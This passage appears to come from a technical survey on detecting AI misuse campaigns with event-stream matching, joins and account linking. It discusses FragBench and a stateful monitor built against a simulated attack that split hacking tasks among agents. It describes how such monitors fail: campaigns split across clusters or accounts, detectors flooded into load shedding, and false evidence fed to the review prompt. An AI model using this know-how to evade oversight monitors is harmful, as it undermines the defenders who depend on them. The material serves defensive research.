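Patterns with repeated events can produce even more matches. Flink's documentation gives the example of the pattern A, B+, C on a stream with one A, three Bs, one C and some unrelated events. If the engine may skip only unrelated events between the Bs, it finds six matches. If it may also skip Bs, it finds seven, one for every non-empty selection of the three. For *n* events of type B, the first rule gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 matches and the second gives 2ⁿ − 1, so 20 requests for credentials would produce 210 matches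 under the first rule and 1,048,575 under the second.

Grouping by account keeps these numbers small for most users, who rarely make many relevant requests in a day. In tests by Poppe and colleagues, dividing the events among more groups made the slower engines much faster. High numbers are a concern mainly for large company accounts, and for defenders who group by something broader than an account to catch attackers who use several accounts.

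A provider that needs to know only whether the plain pattern A, B, C has occurred can avoid the problem. For each account, the detector stores two times: *a*, the time of the latest A, and *b*, the time of the latest A that has a B after it. When an A arrives, the detector sets *a* to the current time. When a B arrives, it copies *a* into *b*. When a C arrives, it raises an alarm if *b* is at most 24 hours old. In the example, both *a* and *b* are 3 when C1 arrives at hour 26, so *b* is 23 hours old and the alarm goes off. The detector stored two numbers, whereas the automaton had up to six partial matches.

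This shortcut doesn't record which events formed the match, but a reviewer can look them up in the log. It also can't check conditions that link events unless the detector keeps a separate pair of times for each host. Engines that support more kinds of patterns need more general methods.

### Three ways to make matching cheaper

Kolchinsky and Schuster start matching from the rarest event instead of the first. If few users send files to outside addresses (event C), the engine stores events of types A and B until a C arrives, then looks back for a B before that C and an A before that B. They call this a lazy automaton because it does no matching until the rarest event arrives, which in the example is at hour 26.

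In tests on about 80 million stock price updates, this let the engine process roughly 10 to 100 times as many events per second, and its peak number of open partial matches was 5 to 100 times lower. The advantage shrinks as the frequencies of the event types get closer, and disappears when they are equal. A fixed order also becomes inefficient if a rare event type becomes common, so Kolchinsky and Schuster designed a second version that chooses the order based on the events it currently holds.

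The lazy method has a drawback for misuse detection that wouldn't matter to a stock trader. An engine that starts from C doesn't detect that an account has done A and B but not yet C. The provider would therefore need a second search to warn a reviewer before the file leaves, or to use unfinished patterns as weak evidence.

Many partial matches share events, so CORE stores them all more compactly as paths through one graph. Adding a new event takes a fixed amount of time for a given pattern, however many partial matches the graph contains. The engine lists the individual matches only when the pattern is complete.

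One test by Bucchi and colleagues resembles misuse detection because partial matches kept accumulating but the pattern never completed. CORE processed about a million events per second on one processor core, regardless of window length. On stock market data, Esper, Flink and a third engine, OpenCEP, fell from around 100,000 events per second to fewer than 1,000 when the window length quadrupled. Those windows held only a few hundred events, so a 24-hour window on a busy account could be a harder test for these three engines.

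A billion requests a day is about 11,600 per second, or roughly 1% of the speed that CORE reached. This comparison overstates CORE's spare capacity, because CORE runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each value of the grouping key, and a provider may have millions of accounts. Even so, the provider will probably spend far more on labelling requests with a language model than on matching the labels.

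CORE is less flexible than some slower engines. Each of its conditions can test only one event, except that it can require all events to share a value, such as an account or host. It therefore can't express "each file is larger than the last". The engine by Alevizos and colleagues can, because its automata store earlier events and compare new ones with them.

GRETA counts matches without listing them. For each event, it stores the number of partial matches that end there, which is the sum of the counts for the events that could come just before. If the pattern is A, B+, C and the stream has one A, then 20 Bs, then one C, the counts for the Bs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the count for C is their sum, 1,048,575. GRETA gets this result from 22 stored numbers. Its running time grows with the square of the number of events instead of exponentially.

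On stock transactions, GRETA was up to 10,000 times as fast as engines that built each match first. Flink took 82 minutes with 100,000 events in a window, and SASE didn't finish within hours with more than 500,000. The Flink result is out of date, though. Poppe and colleagues reported that Flink had no repetition operator, so they had to write a separate query for every possible sequence length, but Flink's current documentation describes such an operator.

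The number of matches is also a bad measure of suspicion. Each extra credentials request roughly doubles it, so an administrator fixing many servers could look a million times as suspicious as one fixing a single server. GRETA can calculate other quantities in the same way, such as the total or maximum of an attribute. The size of the largest file that left the network would be more informative to a provider than the number of ways to combine the requests before it.

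### Dropping events under load

An overloaded engine can drop some of its work, as the system by Slo and colleagues does. This is called load shedding. The engine can discard events before processing them or partial matches it has already built.

Dropping events does more damage when patterns are rare. *pSPICE* (2020) tests both methods on a sequence of ten stock price movements, with 20% more events than the engine could handle. The table shows the share of matches each method missed.

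| Method | Missed when 6% of partial matches go on to complete | Missed when 89% do |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping events | 65% | 16% |
| Dropping random partial matches | 26% | 37% |
| Dropping the least promising partial matches | 16% | 32% |

When few partial matches complete, the engine can drop many of them without losing any complete matches. Dropping an event is riskier, because it may be the only one of its type in the window. Misuse patterns are probably an extreme case of the 6% column, since most administrators who ask about a network and then about a password never go on to steal a file.

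Dropping partial matches is still risky at higher loads. In another test, with twice as many events as the engine could handle, it missed 60% of matches even when it dropped only the least promising partial matches. The engine ranks partial matches by how often similar ones have completed before, and a provider has seen few real campaigns, so there is little data for this ranking.

More recent methods lose fewer matches. *SHARP* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs several patterns at once and stores their common parts only once. Under load, it gives priority to partial matches that several patterns share, and to those that have tended to lead to complete matches with little processing. When it had to work in half the usual time, it still found 95% of the matches it would have found without shedding, while random shedding found fewer than 20%.

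SHARP's recall fell to 18% when the researchers abruptly changed the data, and returned to normal after about one window. A detector whose patterns span 24-hour windows might therefore work badly for a day, when the provider most needs it, if an attacker switches to a new method or a new coding tool changes what honest users ask for.

No shedding method can avoid this kind of failure completely, because the engine has to discard some first steps before it knows which second steps will follow. A proof by He and colleagues shows that any method that decides as events arrive can do worse than one that knows the whole stream in advance, and that the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

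They measure the value of what an engine finds by multiplying each pattern's number of matches by a weight. The weights need to be chosen carefully when some patterns match far more often than others. If a minor policy violation matches 10,000 times a day with a weight of 1, a weapons pattern that matches once a day needs a weight above 10,000 to count for more.

Shedding can also create false alarms. Slo and colleagues give an example with two As followed by two Bs, in which the engine should pair the first A with the first B and the second A with the second B. If it drops the first A, it pairs the second A with the first B, a match that the full stream doesn't contain. In misuse detection, dropping a record of an approval would be worse, because the engine would flag an administrator who had followed the rules.

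A provider can usually avoid shedding. The pSPICE tests required a result within a second, but if a person will review the alert, a delay of several minutes does little harm. During a burst, the provider can let events queue and catch up later, and an engine that uses event time will find the same matches. The provider should reserve shedding for patterns that trigger an automatic block, and even then it should never drop approvals. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the detector with trivial requests to make it discard the important ones.

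### Declared patterns and learned detectors

A provider could train a model on past campaigns to recognize misuse, instead of writing patterns. The choice affects what the detector finds and how well people can check it.

A declared pattern is easy to inspect. Each match consists of particular events, so a reviewer can read the requests behind an alert and see whether the classifier labelled them correctly. If a pattern flags many honest users, its author can see which condition to tighten and test the new version on old logs. A learned detector typically produces a score whose cause is harder to find.

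Declared patterns also need little data. After investigating one campaign, an analyst can write a pattern for it the same day, whereas a learned detector may need thousands of labelled examples.

However, a declared pattern matches only the sequence somebody has written down. In an example from Bucchi and colleagues' 2018 paper, an expert knows that a high temperature followed by low humidity at the same sensor usually means a fire. The expert's pattern misses a fire if the humidity reading comes first. Likewise, an intruder who already knows the network might ask about credentials first and look up the layout later, and the pattern A, B, C would miss them.

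The defender can respond by relaxing the order. The 2018 paper uses a disjunction, "temperature then humidity, or humidity then temperature", which finds one more match in its example stream. Writing out every order soon becomes impractical, since four steps have 24 possible orders and six have 720. A partial order is shorter because it fixes only the order that matters. For the intrusion, the defender could require A and B in either order, followed by C, since the file transfer normally comes last.

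EQL can also match events in any order, using a `sample` query. Elastic's *EQL search* recommends this for events that don't always occur in the same sequence or that are far apart in time. But a sample query can't have a time limit, so it will match more and more honest users' accounts as their histories grow.

Each relaxation of the required order increases false alarms. Suppose an honest administrator makes one request of each type during a day, in random order. The administrator then has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the order A, B, C. Allowing A and B in either order raises the chance to 1 in 3, and with no required order the administrator always matches. The real increase may be smaller, because administrators also tend to look up a network before they change anything on it.

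An attacker can also leave out a step or replace it with another. For missing steps, the defender can require any *m* of *k* event types. The pSPICE paper uses such patterns to find any *n* football defenders closing in on a striker, or any *n* buses delayed at the same stop. For replaced steps, the defender can list alternatives or use a broader event type, such as a whole ATT&CK tactic instead of one technique. Both approaches match more honest users and still miss methods that nobody has thought of.

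A provider could also search past cases automatically for human-readable patterns, by looking for sequences that are common in confirmed campaigns and rare in benign accounts. The 482 techniques in the study of 832 banned accounts can form about 112 million three-step sequences. With so many candidates and so few campaigns, some sequences will meet these criteria by chance. The 14 tactics can form only 2,744 such sequences, so searching for tactics first and then refining the promising patterns would be more reliable.

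The provider would then have to test the patterns on campaigns it discovered later and on benign accounts it hadn't used in the search. Even good results would be weak evidence that the patterns can detect misuse that the provider's existing methods miss, because the confirmed cases include only campaigns that those methods caught.

A learned detector might recognise a reordered or unfamiliar campaign that no one has described, but the results above from sensor data and CSTM-Bench give little reason to expect it to do so reliably. No one appears to have published a direct comparison of a learned detector and a CEP engine on AI misuse traffic.

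For now, it makes sense to let declared patterns trigger serious actions such as suspending an account, because a person can check why they matched. A learned detector can search the remaining traffic and send its highest-scoring accounts to investigators, who can write a pattern for any new kind of campaign they confirm.

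## Joining events across sessions and data sources

The patterns so far use labelled requests from a single log. Other logs often hold better evidence, such as which tools an agent used or which card was used to pay for an account. To use that evidence, a detector has to match records in one log with the related records in another.

### A temporal join on hosts

A temporal join pairs events from two streams when they share a key and their times meet a condition. Suppose a company's staff ask questions about hosts (machines on its network) in some sessions and run agents in others. The provider wants to pair each question about a host with any tool call on that host in the next six hours.

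| Requests about a host | Tool calls on a host |
|---|---|
| R1: hour 1, fs-02 | T1: hour 4, fs-02 |
| R2: hour 2, db-01 | T2: hour 9, db-01 |
| R3: hour 9, fs-02 | T3: hour 10, fs-02 |

Three requests and three tool calls make nine possible pairs. Four of them involve two different hosts, so the join rejects them. The time condition decides the other five:

| Pair | Time from request to tool call | Kept? |
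|---|---|---|
| R1, T1 | 3 hours | Yes |
| R1, T3 | 9 hours | No |
| R2, T2 | 7 hours | No |
| R3, T1 | The tool call came 5 hours earlier | No |
| R3, T3 | 1 hour | Yes |

In SQL, the standard database language, the join looks like this:

```
SELECT * FROM requests r, tool_calls t
WHERE r.company = t.company AND r.host = t.host
  AND t.time BETWEEN r.time AND r.time + INTERVAL '6' HOUR
```

The company is part of the key because many companies have a machine called fs-02. According to Apache Flink's *Joins*, this type of query is an interval join, which requires at least one attribute to be equal on both sides and a time limit in both directions.

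### How long to store each stream

If all events arrive in order, the engine has to store each request for six hours. It doesn't have to store tool calls, because a tool call can't match a request that comes after it. Without the time condition, the engine would have to store both streams forever.

The engine has to store events longer when the events they match can arrive late. *Introducing Stream-Stream Joins in Apache Spark 2.3* (Das and Torres, 2018) gives an advertising example in which a click must come within an hour of the ad. If records of clicks can arrive three hours late and records of ads two hours late, the engine has to keep ads for 1 + 3 = 4 hours and clicks for 2 hours. In general, it keeps the earlier event for the time limit plus the longest delay of the later event, and the later event for the longest delay of the earlier one.

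For the hosts, suppose customers' machines upload tool logs up to 24 hours late, and the classifier takes up to an hour to label a request. The engine then has to store requests for 6 + 24 = 30 hours and tool calls for one hour.

An outer join also reports events that have no partner, such as a deletion that nobody approved. As with negation, the engine can report these events only once a partner can no longer arrive. Apache Spark's *Structured Streaming Programming Guide* warns that the wait can be longer if one of the streams receives no data for a while, so a provider shouldn't rely on an outer join to block activity urgently.

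### Looking up an account's status at the time

Some useful facts are old. For example, an account may have passed an identity check two years ago, and a six-hour limit would exclude it. For such facts, the detector needs the latest value that was in force when the user made the request. Apache Flink calls this lookup a "temporal join", and its example converts each order into dollars at the exchange rate that applied when the customer placed it.

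Suppose the account in the five-event example starts unverified, becomes a verified security tester at hour 10, and loses that status at hour 24. The lookup pairs A1, A2 and B1 with "unverified", B2 with "verified" and C1 with "status withdrawn". If an investigator replayed the log a week later, a join to the account's current status would pair all five events with "status withdrawn", and B2 would wrongly look like a violation.

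Whether a user had permission depends on their status at the time, but a provider can use everything it now knows to judge whether the user was an attacker. If it learns today that an account used a stolen card, for example, that is evidence about everything the account did last month.

### Agent runs that overlap

A request happens at one moment, but an agent may run for hours. In 1983, James Allen published a set of relations between two time intervals. The table uses the readings in *(Newtonian) Space-Time Algebra* (2020) to show how run X, which lasts from hour 2 to hour 6, can relate to another run, Y.

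| Relation | Example of Y | Do the runs share time? |
|---|---|---|
| X takes place before Y | Hours 8 to 10 | No |
| X meets Y | Hours 6 to 9 | No |
| X overlaps with Y | Hours 4 to 9 | Yes |
| X starts Y | Hours 2 to 9 | Yes |
| X is during Y | Hours 1 to 9 | Yes |
| X finishes Y | Hours 1 to 6 | Yes |
| X is equal to Y | Hours 2 to 6 | Yes |

Each of the first six also has a reverse, such as "Y takes place before X", which makes thirteen relations. *PAA* (2026) notes that exactly one of them holds for any two runs with known start and end times. It also calculates a probability for each relation when the times are uncertain, which would suit logs timestamped by a customer's unreliable clock.

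A provider looking for one operator behind several agents mostly needs to know whether their runs overlap in time. Two runs share time if each starts before the other ends, which is true in nine of the thirteen relations. The engine can detect this as soon as the second run starts, but it must wait until one of the runs ends to distinguish "X overlaps with Y" from "Y is during X".

*Representation and Processing of Instantaneous and Durative Temporal Phenomena* (Pitsikalis, Lisitsa and Luo, 2021) reports that CEP systems often lack Allen's interval relations and presents a language that has them. *Complex Event Recognition with Allen Relations* (Mantenoglou, Kelesis and Artikis, 2023) adds them to an existing system for recognising events in a stream. For databases, *Cache-Efficient Sweeping-Based Interval Joins for Extended Allen Relation Predicates (Extended Version)* (Piatov, Helmer and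 colleagues, 2020) presents fast join algorithms for them, along with versions that take parameters such as a tolerance. A tolerance is useful because two runs launched by the same program rarely start in the same millisecond.

Overlap in time is weak evidence by itself. Suppose two unrelated accounts each run one agent a day, starting at a random time. Their runs will overlap on about 8% of days if each lasts an hour, and on about 67% of days if each lasts eight hours. The provider therefore has to combine overlap with a key that few accounts share.

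### A sequence as a chain of joins

The sequence pattern A, B, C is also a join. Kolchinsky and Schuster (2018), in *Join Query Optimization Techniques for Complex Event Processing Applications*, prove that a sequence is equivalent to a conjunction (all the events, in any order) with added conditions on their times. For the example pattern, the conditions are

- A, B and C have the same account
- A comes before B, and B comes before C
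- C comes at most 24 hours after A.

On the five events, this join returns A2 B1 C1 and A2 B2 C1, the same two matches that the automaton found under skip-till-any-match.

A join can combine the event types in any order and find the same two matches, but the order affects how much computation it needs. Joining A with B first produces four pairs, because both As come before both Bs. Joining B with C first produces two pairs. Joining A with C first produces only one, because the 24-hour limit excludes A1.

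The differences are larger on a busy account. Suppose a company makes 1,000 requests of type A in a day, 100 of type B and 2 of type C, at random times and spread evenly over 100 hosts, and the pattern requires all three to concern the same host. The expected number of pairs is the number of events of one type, times the number of the other, times the share of pairs that meet the conditions. About half the pairs are in the right order and one in 100 has the same host, so the three possible starting points give

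A with B: 1,000 × 100 × ½ × 1/100 = 500

A with C: 1,000 × 2 × ½ × 1/100 = 10

B with C: 100 × 2 × ½ × 1/100 = 1

The lazy automaton described earlier also saves work by starting from the rarest event, but it doesn't account for how strict the conditions are. If event types A, B and C are equally common and the only strict condition links A and C, the best plan joins A and C first. Kolchinsky and Schuster used planning methods from database research that consider both how common events are and how strict the conditions are. On about 80 million stock price updates, the best of their ordered plans processed 1.7 to 2.7 times as many events per second as rarest-first plans and used about 65 to 85% as much memory.

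Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long pattern. For misuse patterns with a few steps, a program can still compare every order quickly, since three steps have six possible orders and seven have 5,040. In the stock tests, simple rules of thumb also produced orders about as good as those from the exhaustive search.

Someone still has to choose the join order. By default, Apache Flink joins tables in the order the query lists them, and its documentation recommends putting the tables that change least often first. An analyst who lists the steps in the order an attacker would take them may be choosing the slowest plan.

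Investigators who search old logs can avoid even more work, because all the events have already been recorded. *High-Performance Row Pattern Recognition Using Joins* (Zhu, Huang and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives the example of searching crime reports for a robbery, then a battery, then a vehicle theft, close together in place and time. If five million reports match "robbery" and 100 match "battery", an automaton that starts from the robberies creates five million partial matches, while a search that starts from the batteries creates only 100. The paper's method uses joins to find the stretches of the log that could contain a match, then runs the automaton only on those. The median speedup was 5.4 times on one database system and 42 to 58 times on another, depending on how the second system stored the data.

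Joins also make it easier to spread the work over many machines. Systems that add CEP to a general stream processor usually run the whole pattern in one operator, which becomes a bottleneck. *Bridging the Gap* splits the pattern into ordinary stream operators and reports speeds up to 150 times higher for equivalent queries. Ziehn, Seidl and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Complex Event Processing in NebulaStream*, automated this translation, so an analyst can still write a declared pattern. Gulisano and Margara (2024), in *Aggregates are all you need*, prove that a single kind of operator, which summarises the events in a window for each key, is enough to express event recognition, but they leave its speed to future work.

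A provider that already runs a stream processor may not need a separate CEP engine. It still needs to choose a selection strategy, because a plain join returns every match, as skip-till-any-match does.

### What a provider can join to its request logs

Each source of evidence has its own join key, and each key links some unrelated people and fails to link some attackers.

| Source | Example of a key | Unrelated people it can link | Attackers it can miss |
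|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Phone number | Successive owners of a recycled number | Those with a new number for each account |
| Payments | Card | Colleagues with a company card, or a thief and the card's owner | Those with a new card for each account |
| Network data | Network address | Students at one university, or customers of one VPN | Those who change address between sessions |
| Tool traces | Host, file path or web address | Users whose software creates the same default folders | Those who use new names in each session |
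| Outside threat reports | Web domain from a known attack | Defenders who are investigating that attack | Those who have since moved to a new domain |

Threat reports are the easiest source to misread because, soon after a company publishes the domains used in an attack, many of the people who ask an AI about them will be security staff checking their own networks. A tool call that sends data to such a domain is much stronger evidence of misuse than a question about it.

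Keys also go out of date. A network address may belong to someone else next week, so the provider should look up who was using it at the time of the request, as with an account's status.

Joins create the most false links when they use values that many accounts share. If 2,000 students share a university's network address, a join on that address links about two million pairs of accounts (2,000 × 1,999 / 2), while a join on an unusual host that three accounts have used links only three pairs.

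Linking accounts only when they match on two keys removes most accidental links, provided the keys are independent. Suppose any two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a network address, and the same chance of sharing a file path. Among a million accounts, an honest user would share an address with about 1,000 others, and both an address and a file path with only about one. But colleagues share both their office network and their file server, so the second key does little to separate them.

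False links also compound when a detector merges linked accounts into groups. If account A is linked to B and B to C, A and C end up in the same group even if they have nothing in common. In a large random network where each account has two false links on average, about 80% of accounts fall into a single group. With an average of half a link, all the groups stay small. Loosening the linking rule slightly can therefore make a useful detector group most customers into a single campaign.

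### FragBench, a detector built from links

In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind and tested it on reconstructions of 24 reported cyber campaigns, including GTG-1002. For six of the campaigns, nobody has confirmed that the attackers used a language model. The researchers divided each campaign into 4 to 16 sub-tasks, made 100 versions of it, and had an AI agent carry out the sub-tasks in separate sessions against mock targets.

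The detector works on a graph in which each point is a tool call or its result. Five types of link connect the points:

| Link | What it connects | Can it cross sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | A tool call and its result | No |
| Order | Consecutive events in a session | No |
| Shared session | Other events in the same session | No |
| Shared resource | Events that mention the same file path, web address, host or network address | Yes |
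| Similar arguments | Events whose tool inputs are nearly identical | Yes |

The system links events that mention the same resource, and weights each link in inverse proportion to the number of events that mention that resource. If three events mention a file and 30,000 mention the temporary folder /tmp, a link through the file weighs 10,000 times as much as a link through /tmp. The system merges events into a chain when one strong enough link or several weaker links connect them.

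A classifier then gives each event a probability of belonging to an attack. Mehta and colleagues tested four graph neural networks, which pass information along the links, and three ordinary classifiers. The seven models had overall F1 scores from 0.88 to 0.96. A judge given single prompts did little better than chance, and the researchers conclude that defenders need to model the links between sessions instead of judging isolated prompts.

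The results don't establish that. The judge was bound to fail because the researchers rewrote the prompts until it accepted them. It also received only prompts, while the classifiers had records of what the agent did. The paper doesn't include a fair comparison, which would give a per-session detector the same tool records.

The ordinary classifiers, which scored 0.88 to 0.905 without a graph network, don't fill this gap because they received the same 121 features as the graph networks. Twenty-nine of these features describe the event itself, such as its tool, its size and whether it succeeded. The other 92 summarise its neighbours in the graph, with 23 for each of four link types. Only the 23 shared-resource features can carry information from another session, so the other 98 features come from within one session. Those 98 may be enough to explain most of the result, but we can't tell because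 no published run leaves out the shared-resource features.

The overall scores also make the detectors look more precise than they are. The table shows results for the best graph network and for the best and worst ordinary classifiers. Its last column is estimated from the published accuracy on the smallest campaign, where nearly all events are benign.

| Classifier | Overall F1 | F1 on single campaigns | Benign events flagged |
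|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.956 | 0.06 to 0.81 | About 5% |
| Small neural network | 0.905 | 0.03 to 0.63 | About 14% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.878 | 0.02 to 0.59 | About 16% |

The overall score is higher than the score on any one campaign because each campaign is scored against all the benign events in the test, so the same false alarms are set against far fewer attack events. By a rough calculation from these scores, attacks make up more than half of all the test events, and a detector that flagged everything would have an overall F1 above 0.7.

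Mehta and colleagues attribute the low scores to small samples, and the smallest campaign has only 16 sub-tasks in its template. But real attacks are also rare, so the single-campaign scores are the better guide to practice. On the smallest campaign, only about 3% of the best model's flags were correct. If the model flagged an honest customer's events at the same rate, an agent producing 100 events a day would get about five flags a day.

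Even the 5% may be optimistic, because the benign data are synthetic. The attack records came from agents that ran tools, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benign records without running anything, so a classifier could do well by telling real logs from invented ones. In an early version of the data, attack and benign records were almost trivial to separate because every benign session stood alone. The researchers then matched the number of sessions and the typical sizes of inputs and results, and added errors to about 30% of the benign sub-tasks. They acknowledge that other differences may remain, and the classifiers had access to both sizes and errors.

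The shared-resource links may also be stronger in this test than in real campaigns. The researchers added connections between sub-tasks, usually by having one write a file that the next one read. The GTG-1002 operators had a control program that combined the results, so their sessions didn't necessarily need to share a file. Versions of the same campaign appear in both the training and test data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on campaigns it has never seen.

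A more informative test could use the public data to train the same classifier first on the 29 features of single events, then with features from the same session added, and finally with features from shared resources added. If the classifier caught more attacks after the last addition at the same false positive rate, including in campaigns held out of training, that would be good evidence that joining sessions helps. Shared resources would still fail to link the sessions of an attacker who changes every file name and host, which is why Mehta and colleagues added links between similar tool inputs.

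## Linking accounts that belong to one campaign

The grouping key determines which events a detector considers together, before it applies any window, pattern or join. In the five-event example, all the requests came from one account. Suppose the user had instead sent the two network questions from one account, the two credentials requests from another and the file transfer from a third. An engine that groups by account would find no match, whatever its window or selection strategy, because no account has all three types of event. The CUSUM detector described earlier would reach scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 for the three accounts, compared with 2 when all the requests came from one account.

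Removing the key produces too many false matches. Suppose 1,000 administrators each make requests of types A, B and C about once every 30 days. Each day, the provider then receives about 33 requests of each type, which form about 6,000 sequences of an A followed by a B and then a C. Nearly all of these sequences involve three unrelated people.

### Splitting campaigns and merging strangers

A rule for grouping accounts can split one campaign over several groups, so that no group contains enough evidence to detect it. It can also merge unrelated people into one group, so that their harmless requests look like steps in a plan. Making the rule stricter reduces merging but increases splitting.

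Grouping by account can cause both errors at once. In its latest misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys (codes that let a program use the model) and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the key's owner and the attackers could have been sending requests under the same account, while any requests the attackers sent from other accounts would have been grouped separately. Banning the account would also have cut off the key's owner, who was one of the victims.

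It can also be unclear what counts as one campaign. The same report covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The affiliates seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation. A rule that linked accounts only by shared tools or servers might not have grouped them together.

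Online platforms have looked for coordinated accounts for years. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists several kinds of detection method, including Sybil detectors, for finding one actor behind many accounts, and lockstep methods, for finding accounts that do the same things at the same times. Many of these methods use links between people on a social network, or between reviewers and products. An AI provider's customers rarely interact with each other, so the provider has to rely on sign-up data, timing and the requests themselves.

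### How Anthropic linked distillation accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

The prompts could also look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

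| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

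Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as its network address. The shared payment methods and timing link accounts to each other, while the other evidence mainly links them to a company. In some cases, other firms in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as coordinated because it used several account types and routes to the model.

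The developers used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A provider could link all of these accounts to the network and still not know which requests belonged to the campaign.

The number of requests per account varies widely between campaigns. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic tied almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 25 responses per account per day, which wouldn't stand out. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba, which are over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the daily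 peak mentioned earlier, each account averaged up to about 860 exchanges. A limit on requests per account might have slowed the second pattern but would have done nothing about the first. (Anthropic may have counted accounts differently in the two cases.)

Anthropic's February announcement gives no figures for how many campaigns Anthropic missed or how many honest users' accounts it linked by mistake. The announcement is good evidence that a provider can link accounts whose operators reuse payment cards, networks and schedules, but little evidence that it can link accounts run by more careful operators.

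### The online stateful monitor

An attacker who avoids these traces still has to send requests that serve the goal. The online stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built for agent misuse tries to link requests by their content. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model with a safety prompt, rates the request and its context from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
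2. An embedding model converts the text into a vector (a list of numbers), giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each cluster of earlier requests from all users. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious requests, removes exact duplicates and ranks the rest by score.
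5. If there is enough evidence, a second prompt asks a language model to read the current request alongside the most suspicious stored ones and decide whether to allow it.

Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. If 100,000 earlier requests form 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

The fifth step happens if the current request has a high score, but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests from other sessions. To detect the second case, the system checks that the *k* highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold and that *k* stored requests are above a minimum score. Suppose *k* is 3, the total must reach 1.5 and each score must reach 0.4. Three requests with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 would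 then trigger a review, although none of them would do so alone.

The second prompt instructs the model to treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. This makes sense for catching distributed attacks, but it makes clustering errors more serious. If the system has merged several security testers into one cluster, their separate work will look like corroborating evidence of a single campaign.

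The monitor doesn't check for a sequence. The model receives the stored requests in order of suspicion, with a score, a session number and some text for each, but no times. A provider could combine the two approaches by using the cluster as the grouping key in a CEP engine, which would look for A, B and C within each cluster. This would work only if the embedding model put all three steps in the same cluster. Questions about a network, a password and a file transfer may not be similar enough unless they mention the same target.

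### Results with simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack system that divided hacking exercises among agents so that none received the whole task. They mixed the agents' conversations with records of ordinary coding agents, web tasks and chats, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one (in one example, 27,200 benign and 272 harmful). They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of benign traffic. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, which is much less capable than current models.

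| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81 to 87% | 2.4 to 3.1% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Standard, looser threshold | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 times | Stateful, looser threshold | 85% | 4.3% |

The stateful monitor was better at every setting in the table. The last two rows are the strongest evidence for it, because it caught the same share of campaigns while refusing fewer than half as many benign conversations. With 50 tasks, though, the 11-point difference at a 1.5% false positive rate is only five or six campaigns.

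In the simulated traffic, the standard monitor caught 55 to 75% of campaigns at low false positive rates without any information from other sessions. In an earlier test emphasised in the paper's introduction, a standard monitor caught the distributed attack only about 20% of the time. A single refusal counts as catching the campaign, so each additional request gives the monitor another chance.

According to Brown and colleagues, the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the false positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. But more benign traffic gives each cluster more chances to collect innocent requests. Even the larger test has far more attacks per benign conversation than a public service is likely to have, so the benefit at real scale could be much smaller.

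The monitor also caught campaigns earlier. With 100 times as much benign traffic, attackers in the slowest cases (the 99th percentile) completed about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 with the standard monitor. However, the researchers count a missed campaign as detected at its end, and each monitor missed at least 15% of campaigns in this comparison, so these two numbers may mostly reflect the length of the missed campaigns.

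The extra processing noticeably delayed only the slowest 1% or so of requests, mainly because the language model was comparing them with other sessions. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that a campaign could be split among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The final version therefore considers a set of related clusters for each request, removes duplicates and ranks the rest.

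The testers also found that the monitor catches repeated jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People developing a jailbreak tend to try many variants, even when they switch accounts, and these variants collect in the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. The monitor also caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second prompt with false evidence.

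### TwinGate: linking requests by learned intent

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable account data. The detector receives a single stream of anonymous requests from all users and has to find the ones that serve the same harmful goal.

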